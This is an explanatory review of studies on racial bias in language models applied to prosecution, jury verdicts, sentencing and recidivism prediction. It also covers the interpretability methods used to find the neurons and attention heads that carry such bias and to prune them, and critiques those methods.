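A model that leans towards prosecution can have unequal effects even if it ignores race. Suppose a town has equal numbers of Black and white residents, and police arrest 300 Black and 150 white residents. If prosecutors charge half of those arrested in each group, 150 Black and 75 white residents face charges. If an AI tool leads them to charge 80%, the numbers rise to 240 and 120. The ratio is still two to one, but the gap has grown from 75 people to 120.

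The ratio can also change if weak arrests are more common in one group. Suppose that 100 of the arrests of Black residents and 20 of the arrests of white residents followed unlawful searches. Prosecutors who dismissed those cases and charged everyone else would charge 200 Black residents and 130 white residents. If they relied on a tool that overlooked the searches, they would charge 300 Black residents and 150 white residents. An audit that changes only the suspect's race can't detect either effect, because the model treats both versions of each report alike. Disparate impact is the closer legal category here because it covers neutral practices that burden one group more than another.

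### Verdicts in a mock trial

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, found a clearer racial gap, this time against white defendants. They repeated a mock-jury experiment, replacing the human jurors with three models from 2024: GPT-4o, o1 (an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial, rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100, and gave a verdict.

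The transcript had 24 versions. The defendant was Black or white and worked as a landscaper or a dentist. One or five people accused him, and the accuser came forward after 5, 20 or 35 years. Each model judged each version 32 times, for 2,304 responses in total.

The odds of a guilty verdict (convictions divided by acquittals) were 1.58 times as high for white defendants as for Black defendants, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.29 to 1.93. This doesn't mean that white defendants were convicted 58% more often. For example, if the models convicted 18% of Black defendants, this ratio would mean they convicted about 26% of white defendants. Having five accusers instead of one had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds of a guilty verdict by about 18.

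Human jurors in the original experiment also judged the white defendant more harshly. Overall, they returned guilty verdicts in 49% of cases, compared with 21% for the models, even though the models gave a slightly higher average probability of guilt. The models' threshold for conviction therefore seems to have been higher.

Race affected the guilt ratings of GPT-4o and o1 but had no significant effect on those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's ratings barely varied, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1, and it almost never returned a guilty verdict. The lack of a significant effect could mean that Claude was less biased, or just that it gave nearly the same answer to every version. The published test statistics for race and guilt ratings are identical to those for the reporting delay, which looks like a copying error, so the verdict odds are safer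 evidence.

One possible explanation is race-crime congruence, the tendency to judge defendants more harshly when the alleged crime fits a stereotype about their race. Someone might associate fraud with white people and street robbery with Black people, for instance, and need less evidence to convict when the defendant matches. To test this, Sun and colleagues asked the models several questions before the verdict, including how typical a sex offender the defendant was. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

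$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

Here *a* is the effect of the defendant's race on the "typical offender" rating, and *b* is the effect of that rating on the guilt rating. The models rated white defendants as slightly more typical offenders and gave higher guilt ratings to defendants they rated as more typical, so the analysis found a significant indirect effect.

The link between race and the "typical offender" rating was very weak, though. The correlation was 0.074, so race accounted for about half a percent of the variation in the rating. The correlation between that rating and guilt was much stronger, at 0.66. The models also rated white defendants as less credible and reported more personal shame about those defendants' behaviour. Sun and colleagues relate the shame to the "black sheep effect", in which people punish members of their own group more severely.

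It is unclear what shame could mean for a model, and this kind of mediation analysis can't show how the model reached its verdict. The model wrote both the "typical offender" rating and the guilt rating, and something else could have influenced both. Answering the questions first may also have changed the verdict. Finding the cause inside a model requires intervening on its components, for example by switching some of them off.

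The experiment is also based on a single sexual assault trial, so it can't show whether white defendants would fare worse in others, or in trials for other crimes.

### Suspects in a murder mystery

In *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) tested models on murder mysteries that gave no personal details about the suspects, then added a gender, a race or a relationship. Race and gender had relatively little effect on the models' reasoning. Relationships, particularly hostile ones, disrupted it much more.

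Lee and colleagues plausibly suggest that developers have concentrated on bias about identity and neglected bias about relationships. But a hostile relationship, unlike a suspect's race, can be evidence of murder because it can be a motive. A model that takes hostility into account is making a mistake only if the rest of the story makes the hostility irrelevant.

The models often wrote that a detail was irrelevant even though it shifted their conclusions. Even when they named the right suspect, the added detail had often affected their reasoning. A lawyer therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to rule out the influence of race.

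### Dialect as the only evidence

The largest gaps against Black defendants come from a study of dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared African American English (AAE, also called AAVE) with Standardised American English (SAE). The researchers adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. Differences in the judgements show what listeners associate with each dialect. For the models, the researchers used written statements instead of recordings and never mentioned the speaker's race.

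The statements were tweets. One set paired 2,019 AAE tweets with their SAE translations. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The other set contained unrelated tweets in each dialect. The pairs isolate dialect better, but the unrelated tweets are more realistic because speakers of different dialects also tend to discuss different things.

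To simulate a trial, the researchers told a model that a person was accused of a crime, quoted the tweet as that person's statement, and ended the prompt with "He should be". They then compared the model's probabilities for "convicted" and "acquitted" as the next word. In another test, they told the model that the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence.

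A model may favour one of these words whatever the defendant says. To correct for this, Hofmann and colleagues divided each word's probability by its probability in the same prompt without the statement:

$$\text{score}(\text{convicted}) = \frac{p(\text{convicted} \mid \text{prompt with the statement})}{p(\text{convicted} \mid \text{prompt without it})}$$

They did the same for "acquitted" and counted whichever word had the higher score as the decision. Suppose a model gives "acquitted" a probability of 0.08 and "convicted" 0.02 without a statement, and 0.06 and 0.03 with one. "Acquitted" is still twice as likely, but its score is 0.75 and the score for "convicted" is 1.5, so this counts as a conviction. The published rates measure how often a statement pushed the model towards conviction, not how often the model would have convicted someone.

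By this measure, the models convicted AAE speakers in 68.7% of cases and SAE speakers in 62.1%. They chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of SAE speakers. The gaps varied considerably between models:

| Model | Convicted, AAE / SAE (%) | Sentenced to death, AAE / SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 / 63.6 | 39.4 / 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 / 60.9 | 33.4 / 30.0 |
| T5 | not tested | 13.1 / 13.0 |
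| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 / 34.5 | 41.0 / 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 / 35.3 | 10.5 / 6.2 |

All of these models are old, and the newest is a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Six of the eight model versions in the conviction test are versions of GPT-2 or RoBERTa, which date from 2019, so the overall rates mostly describe those two models. But the conviction gap was larger in GPT-3.5 (18 percentage points) and GPT-4 (14.5 points) than in the older models, which is a reason not to assume that it disappeared as models improved.

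Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general prejudice against dialects, or against any departure from SAE, could explain the results, and concluded that neither could do so adequately. Individual features of AAE, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to evoke racial stereotypes. However, the paired tweets did not always differ only in dialect. In one published example, the translation also replaced the n-word with "guy", which could affect a model's judgement of the speaker for reasons other than dialect.

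More recent evidence about dialect comes from hiring rather than criminal cases. All 19 models in Törnberg's 2026 study rated AAE writers as less hireable. This makes it more plausible that newer models would also penalise AAE speakers in criminal cases, but hiring results don't show how large that penalty would be.

### Prison sentences and reoffending

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on criminal cases from China. They took 1,100 real judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender or wealth, or the level of the court, which produced 177,100 versions of the cases. The changes covered 65 characteristics, including whether the defendant, victim, defence lawyer, prosecutor or judge was Han Chinese or belonged to an ethnic minority. They told each model to act as a judge and give a sentence in months.

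For each characteristic, they estimated a regression of this form:

$$\ln(\text{sentence} + 1) = \gamma + \alpha \cdot \text{characteristic} + \text{case effect} + \varepsilon$$

Because of the case effect, the regression compares each case only with altered copies of itself. The logarithm turns differences into approximate percentages, so an α of 0.05 means the characteristic lengthened sentences by about 5%.

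At a 10% threshold, chance alone would produce about 10 significant results among the 96 comparisons for each model. Hu and colleagues calculated the probability that chance would produce as many as they found, and concluded that 14 of 15 models were biased overall when set to answer with minimal randomness. Demographic characteristics had more effect than others. For example, the defendant's wealth significantly affected sentences in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age did so in only one.

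Ethnicity was only one of many characteristics that contributed to this overall result, so the result doesn't establish that the models gave ethnic minority defendants longer sentences. It does suggest that fixing racial bias alone would leave a lot of unfairness.

Models whose sentences were closer to those of human judges also tended to be more biased. They may have learned the judges' biases along with the usual sentence for each crime. When a defendant's gender affected a model's sentences, women generally received shorter ones, which matches earlier research on human decisions. None of the models was accurate enough to replace a judge, as their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of about 65 months.

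In an earlier study, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) asked models to predict which defendants would commit another crime. They used records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where courts had scored defendants with COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, chose the task to show that a general model can acquire a harmful ability its developer never intended. They did not think anyone should use language models to make these predictions.

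The researchers compared false positives, meaning people who were predicted to reoffend but did not. With race in the prompt, the largest model's false positive rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. When the researchers left race out, the model's ratio fell to 1.5, so stating race made the disparity worse but did not account for all of it.

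The remaining disparity is not comparable to the gap in an audit study, because an audit compares people who are identical except for race, while these defendants also differed in their criminal records and other details. If one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, a predictor can produce more false positives for that group without using race. Ganguli and colleagues also warn that datasets like this one contain errors and measurement biases.

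### Why the results point in different directions

The tests probably disagree partly because they signal race in different ways. GPT-3.5 had the largest conviction gap in the dialect test, but when a later version of it drafted charging memos, the suspect's name and stated race made little difference. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this kind of contrast arises because developers remove openly racist text from training data and train models to avoid racist answers, but until recently few looked for prejudice about dialect.

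They found some support for this by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5 gave much more positive descriptions than GPT-3 when asked directly about Black people, but its associations with AAE were no better. Larger models also showed less prejudice than smaller ones when a prompt mentioned race, but more when it used AAE. Training on human feedback may have reduced bias in response to the cues that developers test, without changing the response to dialect.

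Different cues can also give opposite results on the same legal task. Tonneau and colleagues compared cues on three tasks, one of which asked whether someone had treated the user illegally, and tested three models on each. At least two cues gave opposite results in eight of the nine combinations of task and model, so this must have happened in at least two of the three models on the legal question. A study that used only names could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one that used dialect.

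The type of crime may also matter. If models associate sexual assault with white men and drug dealing with Black men, race-crime congruence would bias them against white defendants in sexual assault cases and against Black defendants in drug cases. The charging experiment included drug cases and found no gap against Black suspects, so it doesn't support this idea. But its models and prompts differed from those in the mock trial. A proper test would change only the crime and keep the model, the racial cue and the strength of the evidence the same.

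The amount of other information the model receives probably affects the size of the gap. A tweet about a bad dream contains no evidence about whether someone committed a crime, so dialect is almost the only thing that can influence the verdict. A police report describes what the suspect did, what the officers found and often how they found it. These details may reduce the influence of race, although Salinas and colleagues found in their audit of everyday advice that adding context can also widen a gap.

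The format of the question can reverse a result. In the mock trial, the models were more likely to convict the dentist than the landscaper when they saw one transcript at a time. But when Sun and colleagues showed o1 both versions together and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty, it chose the landscaper. The racial bias of GPT-4o and o1 disappeared in these direct comparisons, perhaps because two transcripts that differ only in the defendant's race look like a test of racism. Claude mostly refused to choose.

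A deployer who compares two defendants side by side and finds no gap therefore can't conclude that the model would treat them equally in separate cases. Testing each case separately is more relevant because courts and prosecutors handle cases that way.

### How closely the tasks resemble legal work

The charging experiment is the most realistic of these studies. It used actual police reports and produced a document like those that prosecutors write and that companies already offer to draft for them. Its main weakness is that it tested an old model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Pulvino and colleagues suggest that this model may have been too crude to pick up subtle signals in a long report, and that newer models might react more to a name even as they get better at spotting legal flaws. This is speculation, but it means that the small racial gap in 2023 shouldn't be assumed to hold for newer models.

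The score in that experiment is also artificial, since prosecutors don't rate cases out of 100. The racial gap in the score was tiny, but two memos could still recommend the same charge while describing the suspects differently. Pulvino and colleagues partly addressed this by using keywords to count themes in the text, and found no evidence of racial bias there either. However, keyword counts could miss differences in tone or emphasis.

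The Chinese study also used real cases, but courts would be unlikely to leave its task entirely to a model. The mock trial resembles psychological research on jurors more than a real jury, which hears live witnesses and deliberates as a group. The dialect test is the furthest from legal work, because no court would decide a murder sentence from an unrelated tweet. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial. They intended it to reveal what a model associates with a dialect. The test shows that the association exists, but not how much it would matter in a case with real evidence.

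Defendants' own words appear in real cases, such as in police interviews, recorded calls and letters to a judge. If a model summarised this material, its input would still contain dialect even with every name and mention of race removed. Testing the effect of that dialect would require realistic case files with the same statements in both dialects, and enough other evidence for the model to reach a sensible decision without relying on how the defendant speaks.

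A lawyer would usually read the model's draft before anyone acted on it and might catch some errors, but people often defer to automated advice. Pulvino and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges changed their sentencing after receiving algorithmic risk scores. A busy prosecutor might similarly defer to a memo that recommends charges, particularly if the tool is meant to save time. No prosecutors received the memos in the experiment, so it can't show how many charging decisions the model's lean would change.

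## How do researchers decide which neurons carry the bias?

Researchers usually give every neuron or attention head a score, then prune the highest-scoring ones. Testing each neuron directly would take too long. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 feed-forward blocks, or 458,752 in total. Ma and colleagues measured its bias with 64 names and 100 answers per name. Repeating this measurement with each neuron switched off in turn would take about 2.9 billion answers for a single request.

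A neuron's score is only a guess about what pruning it would do. A neuron may be more active whenever the seller is called Jamal Washington and still have no effect on the price. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers have to change its activation and measure the answers again. The accuracy of the guess depends on what the score measures.

### Activations on paired prompts

One approach is to give a model two prompts that differ only in a racial cue and record which neurons react. *Fairness Pruning* does this in models of up to 3 billion parameters. One of its pairs begins "The Black neighbor knocked on the door", and the other version replaces "Black" with "Asian". The score for neuron *i* is

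$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\bar{a}^{(1)}_{i,p} - \bar{a}^{(2)}_{i,p}\right|$$

where *P* is the set of prompt pairs and $\bar{a}$ is the neuron's activation averaged over all the tokens in a prompt. The English dataset has 70 pairs, covering age, gender, appearance and religion as well as race. Both prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens so that the researchers can compare them position by position. That is easy with "Black" and "Asian" but harder with names, because tokenizers split some names into more pieces than others.

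A high score shows only that the neuron reacts to the changed word, not which way it shifts the answer, if at all. Suppose two neurons both become more active for Black-associated names, but one lowers the suggested price and the other raises it. They get the same score, but pruning the first would reduce the bias and pruning the second would increase it. *Fairness Pruning* identifies this flaw in its own score, after finding that pruning the top-scoring neurons could increase or reduce bias.

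The formula also takes the absolute value for each pair before averaging, so a neuron that rises by 1 on half of the pairs and falls by 1 on the other half scores as highly as one that rises by 1 every time. The first neuron may just be sensitive to small changes in wording, while the second responds consistently to the racial cue.

### Activation multiplied by weight

Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so a large change in activation may have little effect if that vector is short. A neuron with an activation of 10 and a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 1, while a neuron with an activation of 2 and a vector of length 3 adds one of length 6. Multiplying activation by weight accounts for this difference.

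Ma and colleagues adapted their version from Wanda (short for "weights and activations"), a method for making models smaller. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores because removing them should affect the model least. Ma and colleagues instead use the highest scores to find the neurons that contribute most.

This kind of score measures how much a neuron adds but not what it adds. A neuron that helps the model write a dollar sign could score highly on every request for a price, whoever the seller is. To find neurons related to race, researchers have to compare the scores for different groups, and the result depends on how they compare them.

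### Gradients

Gradient methods connect a neuron to a particular answer. A gradient measures how much an output would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. Because this can vary with the activation, a method called integrated gradients adds up the effects as the activation goes from zero to its normal value. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, describe an earlier version that applies this to the gap between two groups:

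$$\text{score}_j = \bar{h}_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\left|P(d_1 \mid \alpha \bar{h}_j) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha \bar{h}_j)\right|}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{h}_j$ is the normal activation of neuron *j*, and $P(d_1)$ and $P(d_2)$ are the probabilities the model gives to two groups when it fills in a blank. The variable α scales the activation from zero to its normal value.

Suppose the model has to guess the race of a person whom the prompt calls aggressive. It gives one group a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.2, so the gap is 0.5. If researchers set the neuron to zero, the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.4, and the gap is 0.1. The exact integral is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is how much pruning that neuron alone would shrink the gap. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by calculating the gradient at a limited number of steps.

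The gradient score therefore predicts the effect of pruning better than the other scores do, at least for one neuron on the prompts researchers used to calculate it. It can still fail when they prune many neurons together. If two neurons are redundant, removing either one alone may leave the gap unchanged, so both score close to zero even though removing both would close it.

Gradient methods also need an output with a measurable probability. A one-word answer has one, but an opening offer for a bicycle could be any of hundreds of prices, and the model may write it over several tokens. Researchers could measure the probability of one price, but the neurons that affect that probability may not be the ones that affect the average offer.

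Lin and colleagues propose two scores. The forward score uses prompts that contain a stereotyped word and measures how strongly a neuron pushes the model towards one group. The backward score uses prompts that name the group and measures how much the neuron makes the model's choice of stereotyped words depend on the group. The backward score is closer to an audit study because it varies the group and compares the answers.

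They calculate both scores only for the final vector, just before the model converts it into scores for each word. They argue that neurons in lower layers have little direct effect on the output and that later layers transform that effect. What they call neurons are the entries of the final vector, which are positions in the residual stream rather than units in a feed-forward block. A high score shows where the bias is just before the model answers, which may be far from the part that produced it.

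### Attention to the name

For attention heads, Ma and colleagues use a simpler score. Since the seller's name can affect the price only through the heads, they look for heads that pay a lot of attention to it:

$$S_h = \max_{i \in \mathcal{T},\; j \in \mathcal{T}_G} A_h(i, j)$$

$\mathcal{T}_G$ is the set of tokens in the name, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens after it, and $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j* in head *h*. The head's score is the largest weight from any later token to any token in the name. For example, if the largest weight from a later token to "Jamal" is 0.62, the head scores 0.62. Ma and colleagues also tried averaging the weights but found that the maximum worked best.

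The attention weight shows how much of the name's value vector a head copies, but that vector may be short or contain nothing about race. A head with a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 copies less information than a head with a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2. A model also attends to names for ordinary reasons, such as repeating a name in the answer or choosing a pronoun.

The score can also miss relevant heads. One head might copy information about race from "Jamal" to a later word in the request, and another might copy it from there to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the price. The second head may not attend to the name.

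Other researchers score attention heads by how they affect tests of bias. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, ranks heads by their sensitivity to a set of fairness tests. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), Yang and colleagues score each head using established measures of stereotyping. Such scores are more closely tied to biased behaviour than attention weights are. However, the heads that lead a model to complete sentences with stereotypes may not be the ones that lead it to lower a price.

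### How Ma and colleagues choose what to prune

Ma and colleagues look for components that are influential when the prompt contains a Black-associated name but less so when it contains a white-associated one. For neurons, the procedure has five steps:

1. Take one request, such as advice on buying a bicycle, and insert each of the 64 names.
2. Score every neuron on every version of the prompt.
3. Average each neuron's scores over the Black-associated names, and separately over the white-associated names.
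4. Rank the neurons from highest to lowest, once for each group.
5. Take the top 40% for Black-associated names, remove any neuron that is also in the top 35% for white-associated names, and prune the rest.

The last step is a set difference:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top}_{40\%}(\text{Black}) \setminus \text{Top}_{35\%}(\text{white})$$

For attention heads, the researchers rank by attention score and use fixed numbers instead of percentages. They take the top 40 heads for Black-associated names and remove the top 5 for white-associated names. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads.

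The neuron score in the second step is

$$S_n = \sum_{t=1}^{l} a_{t,n} W_n$$

where $a_{t,n}$ is the activation of neuron *n* on token *t*, $W_n$ is its column of weights, and *l* is the length of the prompt. The score contains nothing about the price that the model goes on to suggest. A neuron can therefore enter the set without having any connection to the low offer.

Multiplying an activation by a column of weights in the formula gives a list of numbers, but the paper also doesn't explain how Ma and colleagues reduced this list to one score or whether they ignored minus signs. If they kept the signs, a neuron's positive and negative contributions could cancel out, and a neuron with a strong negative contribution would rank near the bottom.

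Adding up scores over tokens can be a problem for names, because a name that the tokenizer splits into three pieces adds three terms to the sum instead of one. Nayeem and Rafiei found that tokenizers keep white-associated names whole more often, so neurons that respond to fragments of words could rank higher for Black-associated names. *Fairness Pruning* avoids this by matching the number of tokens and averaging over them.

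Averaging over many first names reduces the influence of any single one, but it can't remove the influence of something all the names in a group share. As in the audit by Salinas and colleagues, the surnames are all Washington or Becker, so a neuron that responds to the US capital or the first president could be mistaken for one that responds to race.

Ma and colleagues chose the thresholds with a grid search. They pruned the model with each of 66 combinations and looked for one that reduced bias while keeping the suggested prices plausible. They don't mention setting aside separate purchase requests for this step. If they tuned the thresholds on the requests they later used to measure bias, the results for those requests probably look somewhat better than they would on new ones.

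### Neurons that rank the same for both groups

The set difference can select neurons that don't respond to race at all. This reference's own toy example, which is not from the paper, has a model with 100 neurons, each with the same score for Black-associated and white-associated names, so the two rankings are identical. Removing the top 35 for white-associated names from the top 40 for Black-associated names leaves the five neurons ranked 36 to 40. The rule prunes these five even though race made no difference to their scores.

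It can also leave out neurons that respond strongly. The table shows four possible neurons from a model in which the rankings differ.

| Neuron | Rank for Black-associated names | Rank for white-associated names | Pruned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 38 | Yes |
| B | 20 | 60 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 30 | No |
| D | 45 | 90 | No |

The rule is meant to find neurons like B. But it also selects A, whose rank doesn't change, and leaves out C and D, which rank much higher for Black-associated names.

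The problem is greater for attention heads. If the rankings are identical, the rule takes the top 40 heads, excludes the top 5, and prunes the 35 ranked 6 to 40. The five it excludes attend most to the name. If attention to the name causes the bias, those five should be pruned first.

In a real model the rankings won't be identical, so some of the selected neurons probably do respond to the names. The size of the set gives some idea of how many. With these thresholds,

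$$|\mathcal{D}| = 5\% + |\text{Top}_{35\%}(\text{white}) \setminus \text{Top}_{40\%}(\text{Black})|$$

The set always contains at least 5% of all the neurons, and it is larger only if some neurons in the white top 35% are outside the Black top 40%. A set close to 5% would mean that the two rankings were nearly the same near the cutoffs. The paper's text doesn't state the set's size. Even 5% of the feed-forward neurons alone would be about 23,000 neurons, whereas *Fairness Pruning* prunes at most 40 in a model with 1 billion parameters.

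Equal thresholds would avoid the problem in the toy case, because removing one group's top 40% from the other's leaves no neurons if the rankings are identical. The grid search included equal thresholds, but Ma and colleagues preferred the combination with a 5-point gap. Pruning the extra neurons may have helped because some contribute to the bias, or because pruning more neurons disrupts the model's answers more.

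Which neurons are selected also depends on whether Ma and colleagues ranked them across the whole model or within each layer. Their ranking formula covers all components together, and they don't mention ranking layers separately, but the paper links to no code to settle this. If the ranking covers the whole model, parts with generally larger activations will supply more of the top 40%. Ma and colleagues found that pruned neurons were more common in the feed-forward blocks than among the queries, keys and values. This might reflect where the model handles race, or which parts have many scores between the two cutoffs.

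### The need for a random control

Researchers test the scores by pruning neurons, but a fall in bias isn't enough to confirm the scores. Switching off thousands of neurons could change a model's prices whichever neurons were chosen. It might also make the prices more scattered, which would lower the standardised mean difference even if the gap in dollars stayed the same.

Researchers can test whether the scores help by pruning the same number of neurons chosen at random. If bias falls as much as it did when they chose neurons by score, the scores didn't help. Zhang and colleagues included this random control in their experiment on equal treatment and group differences, but Ma and colleagues don't report one.

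Comparing the selected neurons with others drawn from the whole model would be too weak a test, because many neurons contribute very little to any answer. A stricter control would use neurons with similar ranks in the same layers. Researchers could also split the white-associated names into two halves and apply the rule as if the halves were different races. If the rule works by finding neurons that respond to race, pruning the neurons it selects from this split should not reduce racial bias.

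*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs stricter tests of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons, so standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict social emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that several methods for explaining AI models, including attribution and even causal analysis, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have no learned behaviour to locate.

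### Whether localisation shows where to edit

Even a well-tested location may not be the best place to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with facts in the language model GPT-J, using causal tracing to locate each fact. For example, given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Researchers add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If the probability recovers, those layers seem to hold the fact.

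Hase and colleagues then edited the model's weights to replace each fact with a false one, and compared how well the edit worked with the tracing result for the same layer. Across 652 facts, the correlation was −0.13 at the layer that researchers usually edit, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact, and it was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

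They also tried editing tasks designed to resemble causal tracing more closely. In one of these, the tracing results predicted success to some extent, but choosing an early or middle layer every time still worked better.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar problem with attention heads. They repeated an experiment in which researchers had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 heads. The researchers had trained a simple classifier on each head's output and picked the heads whose classifiers best distinguished true answers from false ones.

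When Wang and Veitch applied the original kind of edit to 16 random heads, it worked much less well than on the selected heads and often had no noticeable effect. But they suspected that this edit was a poor test of whether the choice of heads matters, because it used the same statistics as the method for choosing them. They therefore used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of retraining across all the heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own.

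If edits to several unrelated parts of a model can all produce the change, success in one part doesn't show that the behaviour is located there. Pruning is much more limited than these trained edits, because it can only remove what a component already contributes, whereas a trained edit can add new information to almost any part of the model. If pruning particular neurons reduces bias much more than pruning randomly chosen similar ones, that is reasonable evidence that those neurons contributed to it. It doesn't show that they are the only ones that did, or the best ones to change.

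A deployer who only wants fairer bicycle prices may not care where the bias is, as long as the edit works, but location matters more for judging whether bias is general or task-specific. Ma and colleagues found that pruning works less well across contexts, and they take this as evidence that the model represents bias partly in task-specific ways. Their conclusion assumes that the selection rule found the neurons responsible. If the rule also picks up neurons for other reasons, such as the surname or their position between the cutoffs, the fix could fail in a new context even if the bias were shared across contexts.

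### Whether a neuron has one job

Pruning also removes whole neurons, which limits its precision. Many researchers have thought that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each has several unrelated functions. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. If most neurons are polysemantic, pruning one to reduce racial bias would often damage an unrelated function. This is one reason researchers began using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of features.

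In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this view. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related ones. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on which activations researchers ignore as too weak and on what counts as one job.

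Pruning a neuron by setting it to zero removes both of its poles, the positive activations and the negative ones. If each pole has a different function, pruning the neuron removes both functions.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of Goodfire's evidence, based on a different Qwen model. The researchers found that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, although some are "genuinely polysemantic". When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

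inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questions how far that last result applies to other models. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs on every token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest has so many more neurons, the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This makes larger models harder to study one neuron at a time, but it doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

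Other researchers have found neurons more useful than the older view suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that feed-forward neurons give as compact a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

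One of their examples comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to the model that Ma and colleagues pruned. A neuron in layer 28 helps the model write "John" when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or John the Gospel writer. An automated description based on the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so researchers who looked only at activations would miss what the neuron does.

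The example also shows why the 1% figure doesn't measure the side effects of pruning. This neuron adds one concept, but the model uses it for two unrelated facts, and pruning switches it off for both.

Even if every neuron had a single clear job, bias could still be spread over many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Racial bias could work similarly, with separate neurons for names, neighbourhoods, income and prices that each do something reasonable but together produce a lower offer. Researchers might then understand every neuron involved and still not find one they could remove to fix the bias without affecting anything else.

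## Does pruning those neurons reduce the bias, and does the effect hold in a new context?

Pruning almost eliminated the racial gap when Ma and colleagues tested the model on the same request they had used to choose the neurons. When they chose the neurons using requests about other subjects, pruning removed a little over a third of the gap. They conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. The results fit that conclusion, but they also made the fewest changes to the model in the test with other subjects, which could explain why pruning removed less of the gap.

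### The requests

The researchers wrote 30 purchase requests with help from a language model and ran them through Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They kept the ten with the largest racial gaps, which were for a chair, a car, an oven, a mattress, a grill, a television, an air conditioner, a camera, a bicycle and a piano. Each request named the product and the seller and asked for an opening offer in US dollars. It didn't describe the product, so the model had little except the seller's name to tell sellers apart.

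With 64 names and 100 answers per name, each request produced 6,400 answers. If half of these were for each group and the answers were independent, the standard error of the SMD for one request would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{3200} + \frac{1}{3200}} = 0.025$$

This is small compared with the gaps in the experiment, so choosing the ten largest gaps probably didn't inflate the baseline much through luck. But the baseline does overstate the typical gap for purchases. Ma and colleagues also don't report what pruning did to the other 20 requests. Pruning strong enough to cancel a large gap could create one in the opposite direction for requests that had little bias.

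For the other contexts, they used nine more requests, again chosen for their large gaps:

| Subject | Requests | What the model had to estimate |
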